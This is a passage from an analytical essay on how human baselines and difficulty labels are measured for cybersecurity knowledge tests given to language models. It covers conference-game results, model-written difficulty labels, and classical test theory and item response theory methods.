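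With an average of four answers per question, the data give almost no information about which questions are hard. If two thirds of all players would get a question right, there is a 20% chance that four random players would all get it right, making it look trivial, and an 11% chance that at most one of them would, making it look very hard. Some questions probably had no answers, since even a random spread would have left out about a dozen of the 625.

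Nine answers per person are also too few to show how good any one player was. If every player answered nine questions with the same two-thirds chance of getting each one right, about seven of the 279 would get all nine right by luck. CyberMetric can identify a best volunteer, with some uncertainty, because everyone answered the same 80 questions. A top place on the AI Showdown leaderboard is much weaker evidence of skill, and the score also depends on speed. The results therefore can't show whether the best practitioners at the conference would have beaten the best models.

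Each topic received an average of 116 answers. At a failure rate of one third, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and two topics have to differ by about 12 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The players got 19% wrong in Law, their best topic, and nearly 50% wrong in Mobile & IoT Security, their worst, which covers phones and connected devices. If all 21 topics had been equally hard, the lowest and highest failure rates would typically have been about 25% and 41%.

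The difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring topics is therefore probably real, but it could come from the questions as easily as from the players' knowledge. Models may have written harder questions about connected devices. The order of the topics in the middle is mostly noise. Sanchez singles out Privacy, where players got over 80% right, and RSAC singles out Law, at 81%, but the data can't distinguish the two. The figure of 116 answers per topic is an average. Because players chose their topics, popular ones may have several times as many answers as unpopular ones, and the margins of error for the unpopular ones would be much wider.

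RSAC also compares the players' best topic with the models' worst. Players got 19% wrong in Law, and the models got 17% wrong in Open Source Tools. The margin of error on the players' figure is about seven points, so the two rates are practically tied. The models' overall lead is much more certain. If 17% is the average failure rate of all the models in their worst topic, their rate across the whole test can't be higher, so the players are at least 16 points behind overall.

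Letting players choose their topics affects the overall comparison too. Someone who picks cloud security because they work in it will do better than on a random question, so the human average may overstate how much players know across all the topics. The models also presumably answered every question once, while people's answers were concentrated in the topics they chose. If many players chose a hard topic, the human average would fall even though nobody knew any less. Weighting the models' scores by the number of human answers to each question would correct for this difference in topic mix, but neither post mentions doing so.

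### Who played

Event Marketer's *Inside RSAC 2025 in San Francisco* (2025) reports a record attendance of 44,000, so the 279 players were about 0.6% of the people at the conference. They noticed the game, had a few minutes free and liked the idea of competing against an AI. The game probably attracted confident people, and may also have attracted people with time to spare, who are not necessarily the most senior.

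RSAC argues that the players were "hardly novices" because nearly half of its conference attendees have at least ten years' experience. That figure, 49%, covers everyone who attended the 2026 conference, a year after the game. A trade show of that size also draws sales staff, recruiters and investors, some of whom may have spent ten years in the industry without doing technical security work. The headline calls the players human experts, though RSAC acknowledges in a footnote that they are a convenience sample and "not a random sample of cybersecurity practitioners".

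The players' experience would make a difference, but probably not enough to reverse the result. If CyberMetric's 16-point gap between veterans and the least experienced practitioners applied here, and only 20% of the players were veterans instead of 49%, the human average would be about five points lower than RSAC's description implies. The models' lead is at least three times that. Veterans could have come much closer to the models than the average player did, but checking this would require scores broken down by experience.

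### What the clock does to people

Tihanyi and colleagues give a time of 40 to 60 minutes for CyberMetric's 80 questions, or 30 to 45 seconds per question. Their volunteers worked at their own pace, so they could spend two minutes on a hard question without penalty, whereas in AI Showdown taking longer to think lowers a player's score.

Test designers call a test speeded when scores depend on how fast people work as well as on what they know. A time limit makes a test speeded if some people would have answered correctly with a little more time, for example to read a long question in a second language, recall a half-forgotten detail or rule out a tempting option. A penalty for slow answers can also make guessing the better choice even when time remains.

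Scoring for speed can reward players for guessing early. Suppose, hypothetically, that a correct answer is worth 100 points, minus two for every second that passes. After five seconds, a player has narrowed the options to two and has a 50% chance of being right. Another 15 seconds of thought would raise the chance to 65%. Guessing now earns 90 × 0.5 = 45 points on average, and waiting earns 60 × 0.65 = 39, so a player who wants to top the leaderboard should guess. But RSAC's failure rate apparently counts wrong answers and ignores points, so guessing early makes the player look less knowledgeable.

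Familiar terms become more attractive under these conditions. Sanchez reports that players often chose multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, when it was among the options. The team wanted to find out whether people could answer faster by instinct, and she takes this as a sign that they could. The choices show that players used instinct, but not that it led them to correct answers. Multi-factor authentication is good advice in many situations, so choosing it by habit would often earn a point, but it would lose one whenever the question asked about something else. Sanchez doesn't report how often it was the correct answer when it was offered, which would show whether the habit helped.

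None of this applies to the models. A program sends the question and records the reply, and neither the prompt nor the scoring has to reflect how long the reply took. Sanchez writes that the penalty highlights the models' instant responses. Speed is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that a model knows more. Many recent models reason at length before answering, so the closest equivalent of a time limit would be a cap on how much text they may write first. The posts don't mention one.

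A time limit helps a human baseline in one way, by leaving people little time to look things up. Two CyberMetric volunteers had enough time to consult GPT-3.5. AI Showdown players had much less reason to, because they would have lost points while copying a question into a chat window. Their average is therefore probably closer to what people can recall unaided, but also to what they can recall in a hurry.

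The effect of the time penalty on the players' scores is unknown. The experienced CyberMetric volunteers averaged 75% and the players 67%, but the questions and the people also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to time. RSAC could look at response times, which the game must have measured to deduct points. However, people take longer over questions they find hard, so slow answers would probably be wrong more often even if the penalty had no effect. A clean estimate would require randomly splitting similar people into two groups that answer the same questions, one with the penalty and one without.

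### The same questions without options

RSAC also notes that the models' accuracy "drops substantially" when the same questions are open-ended, though its post doesn't give the size of the drop. RSAC's explanation is that multiple choice tests whether someone can recognize the right answer among four, which suits systems trained to find patterns in huge amounts of text.

Removing the answer options inevitably lowers scores somewhat, because nobody can then gain points by picking a letter at random. Under the correction for guessing, a model that scores 83% with four options would score about 77% without them, and the players' 67% would fall to 56%. People also benefit from recognizing an answer, as the popularity of multi-factor authentication suggests. The models' drop would count in people's favor only if people lost less, and RSAC reports no open-ended results for people.

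Such a comparison would also need fair grading. When Ji and colleagues tested people on CTFKnow, they found that people tend to answer open-ended questions briefly. They judged that using a language model to grade such short answers could introduce significant bias, though they used one to grade the models' answers. A conference player typing on a phone against a clock would write even less.

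## Difficulty labels assigned by question writers and by models

Collecting enough answers to measure how hard each question is takes time and money, while labeling its difficulty takes almost none. The label can come from the question's author, a reviewer, or the language model that wrote the question. RSAC also sorted its questions by difficulty before anyone played.

A difficulty label is a prediction about how people will do on a question. Labeling a question "expert" means predicting that fewer people will get it right and that experienced people will do better on it than beginners. Test designers use the term item discrimination for how well a question separates strong from weak test-takers. A question can be hard without discriminating at all. For example, beginners and veterans would both miss a question about the catalog number of an obscure vulnerability, because hardly anyone remembers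 it.

### Novice and expert items in SECURE

For *SECURE*, Bhusal and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o the address of a web page about an attack technique or a software weakness and asked for up to five questions for "novices" and up to five for "experts". A novice was someone with one to two years of experience in security, and an expert someone with at least five. Novice questions were supposed to cover fundamental concepts, and expert questions advanced technical details, problem-solving and implications. The levels were instructions to the model, and nobody measured afterwards how difficult the questions were.

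On average, the seven models scored 2.31% higher on expert items than on novice items in CWET, the subset on software weaknesses. In KCV, where they could consult each vulnerability's official record, they scored 5.44% lower on expert items. Bhusal and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. If they are relative, the gaps are about 2 and 4.5 percentage points.

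Both gaps are small given the number of items. If half of CWET's roughly 1,000 items carried each label, one model's scores on the two halves would typically differ by about two points by chance. For the 466 statements in KCV, the typical difference would be almost four points. Averaging seven models removes only part of this noise, because models tend to miss the same items.

Bhusal and colleagues take the CWET result as a sign that models can excel even in specialized areas, but the result would look the same if the labels had little to do with difficulty. ChatGPT-4o wrote both kinds of question from the same pages, and a model trained on such a page has probably seen the advanced detail about as often as the basic definition. People learn the definition in an introductory course but may never come across the detail unless their job involves that weakness.

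The KCV result may be closer to real difficulty, since an expert statement could require the reader to combine several parts of the record. The result could also come from the mix of true and false statements. Rejecting true statements made up a larger share of the models' mistakes when they had the record than when they did not. If more of the expert statements were true, this tendency alone would lower the models' scores on them.

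Wording can also make a question hard. One question in SECURE asks why an attacker would set up a rogue master, a device that poses as the controller in an industrial network. The correct answer is "Sending legitimate control messages to devices", and only ChatGPT-4 chose it. Bhusal and colleagues suspect that the word "legitimate" misled the other models. Such a question may be hard for both novices and experts.

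Answers from the 14 human participants in SECURE could be used to test the difficulty labels, but Bhusal and colleagues report scores only by subset and by profession. If the 75 items the participants answered were split evenly between novice and expert, the answers would be enough to detect a score gap of about ten points between the two levels. This check would be coarse, but it would need no new data.

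### Items that are hard for models in CyberCertBench

Keppler and colleagues measured the difficulty of each item in CyberCertBench by the share of models that answered it correctly. They then ranked the items in each test by this share and divided them into three equal groups, called hard, medium and easy. No people answered the items, and the assumed 80% pass mark can't show which items people would find hard.

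Because every test is cut into thirds, "hard" refers to a different level of difficulty in each one. The 45 models in the results averaged about 94% on the 80 CyberMetric items. Even if all their mistakes had been in the hard third, they would still have averaged 82% there. They averaged 51% on all the questions about Fortinet's security products, so an average Fortinet item is much harder for these models than a "hard" CyberMetric item.

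Keppler and colleagues also wanted to know what makes an item hard, so they had GPT-5 read the three groups and describe them.

| Level | What the items require, according to GPT-5 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Recalling one definition or widely known fact | The purpose of a web application firewall |
| Medium | Applying a concept or choosing between plausible options | Compressing an IPv6 address |
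| Hard | Knowing how one vendor's product behaves | Which routing rule takes precedence in a Fortinet network |
| Hard | Knowing the terms and phases of a formal standard | Which activities belong to the "assess" phase in ISA/IEC 62443 |

These descriptions were a poor guide to the difficulty of new items, although they sound plausible. GPT-5 used them to sort items into difficulty groups, and it had not seen those items when it wrote the descriptions. Keppler and colleagues scored the sorting with F1, which is high when a model finds most of the items in a group and adds few wrong ones. GPT-5 averaged 39.0% over six tests, compared with 33.3% for random sorting. It scored 36.7% with descriptions it had written without knowing which items the models had missed, so seeing the real difficulty groups added only about two points.

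The best average for a single test was 48.9%, on Fortinet's 43 items about industrial systems. If a fifth of those items were held out for the check, that average comes from about nine items per run. On CyberMetric, where few items are hard for models, GPT-5 scored 23.9%, worse than random sorting. Keppler and colleagues note that GPT-5 may have the same knowledge gaps as the models whose mistakes it explains.

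Items can end up in the hard group for reasons other than advanced content. If an answer key is wrong, most good models will disagree with it, and the item will look hard. Keppler and colleagues reviewed all the keys by hand but acknowledge that some errors may remain. Their scoring also gives no partial credit on items with several correct options. Someone who guesses, knowing that two of four options are correct, will pick the right pair one time in six, compared with one in four on an item with one correct option.

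People may well find different questions hard than models do. Keppler and colleagues suggest that models struggle with vendor details and formal standards because little text about them is available on the web. A person's knowledge depends more on their job. An engineer who configures Fortinet firewalls every day would probably know which routing rule takes precedence but might not know the phases of an industrial standard. GPT-5's list of typical features of hard CyberMetric items also includes exact tool commands, such as `nmap -sS`, a common way of scanning a network. Many penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, type this command routinely.

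Keppler and colleagues also made a harder "PRO" version of their tests by removing every item that at least two of three small models got right. This cut 217 of the 437 certification items. Ministral 3B, one of the three, fell from 62% to 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Much of that drop comes from the filter itself, which kept items that most of the small models had missed, so other models' scores on the PRO items are more informative. The PRO version can separate strong models from weak ones, but the filter doesn't show how well people would do.

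### Knowledge types and job roles in CSEBenchmark

CSEBenchmark labels topics by type of knowledge, and these labels are easy to mistake for difficulty levels. Wang and colleagues divided security knowledge into 345 topics and asked two practitioners to label each one, with a more experienced expert settling disagreements. They labeled 121 topics factual (to be memorized), such as HTTP status codes; 136 conceptual (to be understood), such as the inner workings of the encryption protocol SSL; and 88 procedural (to be practiced), such as using Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic.

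GPT-4o, the best model, scored 94.85% on factual items, 94.84% on conceptual items and 81.83% on procedural items. Difficulty also varied widely within each type. At least one model scored 90% or more on 46 of the 88 procedural topics, including basic commands such as `ping` and `grep`. No model reached 80% on four factual topics, including sandboxing (running a suspicious program in isolation).

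Knowledge type also varies with subject. All the items on web technology and programming are procedural, and they make up 4,738 of the 8,004 procedural items. The low procedural scores may therefore partly reflect which tools and languages the test covers. Multiple-choice items also test only whether someone remembers a procedure, and a practitioner who doesn't remember it might still carry it out correctly with the help menu open.

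A difficulty label also can't show whether a question is sound. One factual question is about which extra measure would improve the security of local authentication, where each computer stores its own user accounts. The marked answer is the use of SSL, but many administrators would also consider another option, "centralized user management", reasonable. Wang and colleagues interpret the models' inconsistency as a gap in knowledge, but an ambiguous question could also cause inconsistent answers.

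Wang and colleagues also calculated how well each model matches six jobs advertised by Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They chose the CSEBenchmark topics that they thought each job description required, and reported the model's accuracy on those topics as its match score. For example, an Amazon posting for a security engineer asked for experience in systems, network or application security, which they translated into topics such as Linux security and web attacks.

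No model reached 90% for any of the jobs, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't yet fully meet real job requirements. The match score only measures how many quiz questions on the chosen topics a model got right. Nobody who holds one of these jobs took the test, so the models' scores can't be compared with an employee's. Jobs that require experience also require judgment and practice, which these questions don't measure. The models rank in nearly the same order for each job as they do overall, so the match score adds little information about which job suits which model.

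### Can models predict what people find hard?

Difficulty labels like those in SECURE would be much more trustworthy if models could judge how hard a question is for people. Three studies have tested whether models can do this, using school and professional exams whose difficulty was already known, but none used security questions.

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) compares models' difficulty ratings with official difficulty values for 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. The official values come from item response theory, which estimates difficulty from students' answers. Ten models rated each question from 1 to 10 under up to eight prompts. The paper compares the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

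Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to predict the difficulty of 4,183 questions from four sources. The models saw the correct answers, as a question writer would. USMLE, the American medical licensing exam, is the closest of the four to a security knowledge test. Over 300 medical students had answered each of its questions.

| Exam | Items | Human difficulty measure | Average correlation across models | Best model |
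|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEM | 1,031 | IRT values | 0.27, with each model's best prompt | 0.37 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| USMLE | 667 | Based on the share of correct answers | 0.13 | 0.36 (GPT-5) |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | IRT values | 0.30 | 0.49 (GPT-4.1) |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | Easy, medium or hard | 0.29 | 0.50 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| SAT math | 1,385 | Easy, medium or hard | 0.41 | 0.56 (Qwen2.5-32B) |

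These correlations are weak. If the ratings and the true difficulties both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a model with a correlation of 0.37 picks the harder of two random questions about 63% of the time. A correlation of 0.13 corresponds to 54%, barely better than chance. GPT-4o, which wrote SECURE's novice and expert items, reached 0.19 on USMLE, or about 56%.

The best results are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best model, and for ENEM the best prompt, after seeing all the scores. The ENEM questions may have been unusually hard to rate because Brant and colleagues translated them into English and replaced the figures in 393 of them with text descriptions.

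Models also tend to rate questions as easier than they are. All ten models in the ENEM study underestimated difficulty, most by about one point on the ten-point scale and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Adding a constant to every rating corrects this bias but doesn't change how the questions rank. Giving every question the average difficulty produced a smaller typical error than any of the models did, although it doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

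Models might rate difficulty better if told whose difficulty to estimate, as ChatGPT-4o was in SECURE. Brant and colleagues tried this with four models by adding "students in" and the name of one of seven countries to the prompt. The average ratings differed by only about 0.35 points between countries, and only one model's ratings shifted in line with the countries' actual reading results. Li and colleagues had models imagine being weak, average or strong students. No single role helped consistently, but averaging the ratings from all three roles and the plain prompt raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. On USMLE, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.16.

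More capable models weren't reliably better at rating difficulty. GPT-5 averaged 0.34 across the four sources, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues also estimated difficulty from the models' own right and wrong answers, and these estimates agreed even less with the human values than the models' explicit ratings did. This matters for CyberCertBench, whose levels come from models' right and wrong answers. Brant and colleagues cite a more encouraging study by Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2025), in which difficulty values based on the answers of a diverse group of models correlated highly with human ones. The approach may work for some subjects and some groups of models, but nobody has shown this for security questions.

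The ratings of different models also agreed more closely with each other than with the human data. Agreement among three models on a question's difficulty is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how hard people will find it.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to sort 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard. They measured agreement with the official levels using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalizes confusing easy with hard four times as much as a miss by one level. The best of these models, GPT-4.1, scored 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model trained on questions with known levels, scored 0.625. This difference could be due to chance, since only 217 questions were held out for testing.

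A setting that controls randomness had a larger effect. At the setting's default value, GPT-4.1 reached only 0.447 and put 53.5% of the questions in the right group, compared with about a third for guessing. All the models struggled to recognize hard questions, and GPT-5.4, the newest tested, tended to underestimate difficulty. This is not fully independent confirmation of Li and colleagues' results, because the two studies share several authors and probably many questions.

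Wang, Jiao and colleagues conclude that people should be cautious about using models to write questions at a chosen difficulty. None of the three experiments tested this directly, since the models only rated existing questions. Writing to a target level might be easier than rating, because the writer can choose a basic or an obscure topic. To find out, researchers would have to give people questions that a model wrote for each level.

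### What labels are good for and how to check them

An unchecked difficulty label can still help a test designer avoid writing too many questions about basic definitions, or choose a varied batch of items to pretest on people. The CyberCertBench groups are useful for finding topics that models get wrong, as long as readers understand that "hard" means hard for those 45 models. But a model's score on items labeled "expert" is evidence that the model knows what experts know only if someone has tested the label on people.

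Checking whether a set of difficulty labels separates easier items from harder ones on average takes far fewer answers than measuring the difficulty of every item. Suppose 40 people answer 50 novice items and 50 expert items, and the share of correct answers varies by about 20 points from item to item. A gap of more than about eight points between the average shares for the two groups of items would then be unlikely to come from chance. RSAC's 2,439 answers are probably enough to compare its difficulty levels this way.

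Participants in a human baseline should include known numbers of beginners and veterans. If the difficulty labels are right, the veterans' lead should be larger on the expert items than on the novice items. If both groups do badly on the expert items, the items may be hard for some other reason, such as obscure details, confusing wording or wrong answer keys. A specialist should review the items that the veterans missed before anyone counts them as difficult.

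## Difficulty estimated from who answers correctly

Researchers can check a difficulty label against people's answers, which show how many people got an item right and who they were. People who do well on the rest of the test should be more likely to get a sound item right.

### Share correct and discrimination

Classical test theory, the older of the two main ways to analyze a test, describes each question with two numbers. Difficulty, P, is the share of a group that answers correctly, so a high P means an easy question. Discrimination, D, is P among the highest scorers minus P among the lowest scorers. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a widely used physics test, gives 0.2 as the usual minimum for D. If D is close to zero or negative, the question may be poorly worded, or most people may have guessed.

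Many test designers use a correlation instead of D. They score the item 1 or 0 for each person and correlate it with the person's score on the other items, leaving the item out of the total so that it doesn't correlate with itself. The correlation should be clearly positive. A negative one means that the people who know most about the subject tend to miss the item.

If clearly fewer than 25% of people get a four-option item right, something must be leading many of them to the same wrong option. They may share a misconception, the wording may mislead them, or the key may be wrong. P alone can't distinguish these causes, but D helps. The strongest test-takers should fall for a misconception less often than the rest, but if the key is wrong they should be marked wrong more often, because they recognize the correct answer.

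Some items on the physics test are very hard but sound. Each item has five options, so guessing would give 20%, and the wrong options describe common mistaken ideas about motion. Wang and Bao analyzed the answers of 2,800 American university students who had not yet taken the course. Fewer than 20% got items 17 and 26 right, yet no item had a D below 0.2.

### CyberMetric's five hardest items

Tihanyi and colleagues list five CyberMetric items on which at most 25% of the 28 volunteers chose the official answer. The volunteers got 66% of all items right on average, so bad luck can't explain scores this low. The scores are not clearly below chance, though, because blind guessing would produce seven correct answers out of 28 on average, and only two or fewer would be hard to explain by guessing.

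The paper prints the five questions without their answer options or keys, but the wording alone suggests that they are hard for different reasons.

| Item | Topic | Possible reason people missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | NIST's advice on creating a strong password | Many people learned older rules |
| 41 | The "essential requirement" for the security of DLIES, an encryption scheme | The expected answer seems to come from a 2023 guideline |
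| 42 | Which document gives the recommendation for elliptic curve cryptography | Several organizations publish one |
| 61 | The primary goal of an information security governance strategy | Such a strategy has several goals |
| 45 | The purpose of monitoring systems | Monitoring has several purposes |

The password item is probably hard for a good reason. Tihanyi and colleagues discuss a related question, how often people should change their passwords. Many older guidelines required a change every 30 days, but NIST, the American standards agency, now advises one only if there are signs that someone has stolen the password. A practitioner who learned the old rule would answer confidently and get it wrong, much like the physics students. But some of CyberMetric's sources were up to ten years old, so someone should check that the answer key follows the current advice.

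The DLIES item seems to ask for key sizes recommended by BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. BSI requires at least 3,000 bits for one number and 250 for another, although Tihanyi and colleagues give the second figure as 250 in one sentence and 256 in the next. A cryptographer asked for the essential requirement might think first of the mathematical problem an attacker would have to solve, which may or may not be a mistake depending on the other answer options.

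The remaining three items look worse. NIST, BSI and the internet's standards body have all published recommendations on elliptic curves, and the question doesn't name any of them. In some management certificates, the standard answer to the governance question is that security should support business goals, so the question may be fair to managers and hard for engineers. The monitoring question should be easy for a beginner. Monitoring helps to detect attacks, deter misuse, check that other controls work and meet legal duties. If three quarters of the volunteers disagreed with the key, it was most likely because at least two options were defensible.

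The volunteers' answer sheets could settle most of this. If the five veterans with more than ten years' experience mostly chose the official answer to the monitoring question, that answer is probably sound. If they mostly agreed on a different option, that option is probably also correct. D would be little help with so few people. The top and bottom quarters of 28 people have seven members each, so the standard error of D for an item with 25% correct would be about 0.23, above the 0.2 threshold. With 2,800 students it is about 0.02.

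Dropping all five items would raise the experienced volunteers' average from 75% to between 78% and 80%. GPT-4o would still be far ahead of them, but its six-item lead over the best volunteer could shrink to one item if that volunteer missed all five and GPT-4o missed none.

### Separating ability from difficulty

The share correct depends on who takes the test. CyberMetric's beginners averaged 46.5% and its experienced volunteers 75%, on the same items. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together. Its most common form for multiple-choice items gives the probability that a certain person answers a certain item correctly:

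P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the person's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the probability rises with ability.
- c is the probability that someone with very low ability gets the item right, usually close to the chance level.

Suppose an item has four options, c = 0.25, a = 1 and b = 1. Someone with average ability (θ = 0) has a 45% chance of answering correctly, and someone with θ = 2 has an 80% chance. If a were 2, the chances would be 34% and 91%, and the item would separate the two people much better. If a were 0, everyone would have the same 62.5% chance, and the item would contain no information about ability.

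*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which applies item response theory (IRT) to language models, describes an item's difficulty, b, as the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. This is exact when the guessing parameter, c, is zero. When c is 0.25, a test-taker with ability b has a 62.5% chance. An item gives the most information about test-takers whose ability is close to b, and it gives more when its discrimination, a, is high.

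The Rasch model, the simplest version, ignores guessing and gives every item the same discrimination a, so items differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter model also estimates a for each item, and the three-parameter model estimates the guessing parameter c as well. Researchers can also fix c in advance. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, uses a single difficulty per item and sets c to 0.25 for its four-option questions on hazardous knowledge.

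A program fits any of these models to a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per person and one column per item. It searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the table most probable. One way is to guess everyone's ability from their total score, find the difficulties that best fit those abilities, revise the abilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the program also needs a fixed zero point, usually the average ability. In the Rasch model, this difference is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, measured in logits.

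An item that everyone gets right has a best-fitting difficulty of minus infinity, so many programs add a mild prior assumption that difficulties are not extreme. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) found in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that a standard IRT program failed to reach a solution on four of six large benchmarks, which they attributed to ill-conditioned data.

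If everyone answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the share of correct answers. IRT is more useful when people answer different questions. In AI Showdown, where players chose their own topics, IRT could in principle account for strong players choosing hard topics, but an average of four answers per question is far too little data for that.

### How many people it takes

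The program can estimate each item more precisely when more people answer it. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for an item of average difficulty with a = 1, if abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit.

| Respondents | Margin for difficulty b (Rasch) | Margin for discrimination a (two-parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | ±1.2 | ±1.4 |
| 28 | ±0.8 | ±1.0 |
| 100 | ±0.4 | ±0.5 |
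| 200 | ±0.3 | ±0.4 |
| 350 | ±0.2 | ±0.3 |

These margins are best cases, because the calculation treats each person's ability as known and ignores guessing, which widens the margins by about 30% on a four-option item. Even so, 28 people are too few to estimate an item's difficulty or discrimination precisely. If an average person had a 50% chance on an item, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 31% and 69%. The margin for discrimination runs from 0 to 2, so the data could not separate a useless item from an excellent one.

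By common rules of thumb, a Rasch model needs at least 100 people and a two-parameter model needs several hundred. The volunteer studies had between 14 and 30 people. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), which introduces a test for aeronautics students, used classical test theory partly because IRT usually requires larger samples.

With few test-takers, an IRT model with more parameters can predict answers less well. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 language models answer 2,000 mathematics questions, hid a fifth of the results and checked how well each IRT model predicted them. They measured how often an IRT model gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. The Rasch model reached 89.8% and the two-parameter model 85.2%. The two-parameter model reached 90.4% only when the researchers added a prior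 that pulled the parameters of all items toward common values.

### Cyber tests with enough human answers

Some cyber knowledge tests have been analyzed this way using human answers, but they are tests for students. One is the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory, which measures whether students understand the basic ideas after a first course in security. *Initial Validation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* describes its pilot, in which 142 students from six institutions took the test and 12 experts reviewed every item. A large majority of the experts judged each item appropriate. The students' answers showed that the test was reliable enough but possibly too difficult as a whole, which the experts' approval could not have revealed.

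Poulsen, Herman and colleagues then gave a revised version of the inventory to 354 students from 29 colleges and universities (*Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory*, 2021). They analyzed the answers with both classical test theory and IRT and concluded that the test is valid and reliable. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment* applies the same two analyses to a harder test for students who have taken several security courses, using answers from 193 students at seven institutions. It describes the test as difficult and reliable, and says it gives more detail about the high performers.

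CyberMetric, SECURE and the car security test did not fit IRT to their volunteers' answers, and their samples of 28, 14 and 17 people were too small for it to be useful. Anyone who wants a cyber test with measured human difficulty could start with the student tests. A model's score on one of them could be compared with a clear reference group, although students who have just finished a first course are not security experts. If about a hundred professionals took the same test, IRT could place them, the students and the models on one scale, as long as the items worked the same way for all three groups.

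### Using models as the test-takers

Many researchers fit IRT to language models' answers instead, because hundreds of models are available and they don't get tired or need to be paid. These studies can be much larger than is usual in human testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses 192 models and 5,255 items from eight benchmarks on safe behavior. Qu and colleagues analyze results from 2,211 models on as many as 12,032 items.

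These fits are useful for comparing models. In the safety study, about ten items, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate its score on several of the full benchmarks, cutting the cost of testing by 97–99%.

The estimates are also stable. Li, Xu and colleagues added five more models to their 35, and the order of the 2,000 difficulties hardly changed. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used only 12 models, from very small to very large, for most of their benchmarks and found that leaving one out made little difference. This stability means that the same questions would be hard for another group of models, but it is not evidence that they would be hard for people.

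Li, Xu and colleagues compared their IRT difficulty estimates with human-oriented ratings of the same mathematics questions, on a scale from the competition-training community Art of Problem Solving. The Spearman correlation was 0.34, close to the 0.37 that the best model reached when it rated Brazilian exam questions. With only the 11 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the correlation fell to 0.28. The share of models that failed each question had a correlation of 0.336, almost as high as that of the IRT estimates, as expected when every model answers every question.

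However, the ratings are a weak substitute for human answers. They are judgments of how hard a problem should be, and researchers now also use language models to assign them. A low correlation could therefore come from poor ratings or from a real difference between people and models. Li, Xu and colleagues describe their measure as the challenge a question poses to models and don't claim that it measures human difficulty.

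They also argue that IRT measures difficulty better than the share of correct answers does, because it gave difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778 to two questions that were each solved by 37% of the models. They attribute the gap to stronger models having solved the first question. A Rasch model can't produce such a gap when every test-taker has answered every question, because it uses only the number of correct answers to each question. The gap probably comes from the 400 simulated test-takers that they added to the 35 real ones.

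Qu and colleagues found better agreement. They fitted a two-parameter statistical model to the answers of 140 models on 500 mathematics problems, each with a human-assigned level from 1 to 5. The median estimated difficulty generally rose with the level, except in some cases, such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. The estimates were also more scattered at higher levels. A trend in medians looks stronger than the agreement on single questions. When Li, Xu and colleagues averaged their models' accuracy within each rating level, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.52 in size on the same data.

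Sun and colleagues cite another favorable result, from the Easy2Hard-Bench project. People judged which of two questions was harder, and their judgments agreed better with the project's IRT difficulty values than with GPT-4's difficulty ratings.

Evidence from outside mathematics is less encouraging. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) had a model answer 14 questionnaire items in the roles of many different people and compared its answers with a Rasch scale fitted to real people. Relative to the other items, two items about malware were 1.8 logits harder for the model than for people, a gap large enough to lower a pass rate from 50% to 14%. On the other 12 items, the model's answers were more predictable than human answers. When it answered repeatedly in the same role, its answers varied only about a third as much as the human-based scale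 implied. The questionnaire relies on self-reports, so it is only indirect evidence about knowledge tests.

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found a similar mismatch in the grading of schoolchildren's short written answers. He combined 890 results from earlier studies and used agreement between human graders to measure how hard each question was to grade. This difficulty had no visible effect on the models' performance, and some of the questions that people found easiest to grade were the hardest for models.

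No comparable study exists for a cyber knowledge test, but the CyberMetric results are suggestive. Tihanyi and colleagues name only two of the five items that people found hardest, those on passwords and DLIES, as similarly hard for models. The other three have vague wording, and on such items a model may tend to choose the same answer as the question writer.

### Small and saturated cyber data

Cyber data for estimating difficulty from models' results is also limited. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page shows the results of eight models from 2024 on 40 capture-the-flag tasks, with partial credit for solving part of a task. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 0.257 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two tasks labeled difficulty 0 had solve rates of 69% (unpacking a program) and 3% (examining an email), and a task labeled 3 had 8%.

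The labels predicted these models' solve rates poorly, but eight test-takers are too few to estimate difficulty precisely. The margin of error for a Rasch difficulty would be about ±1.5 logits even if the eight were independent, and related models tend to fail on the same tasks. Which tasks are hard for models may also have changed since 2024.

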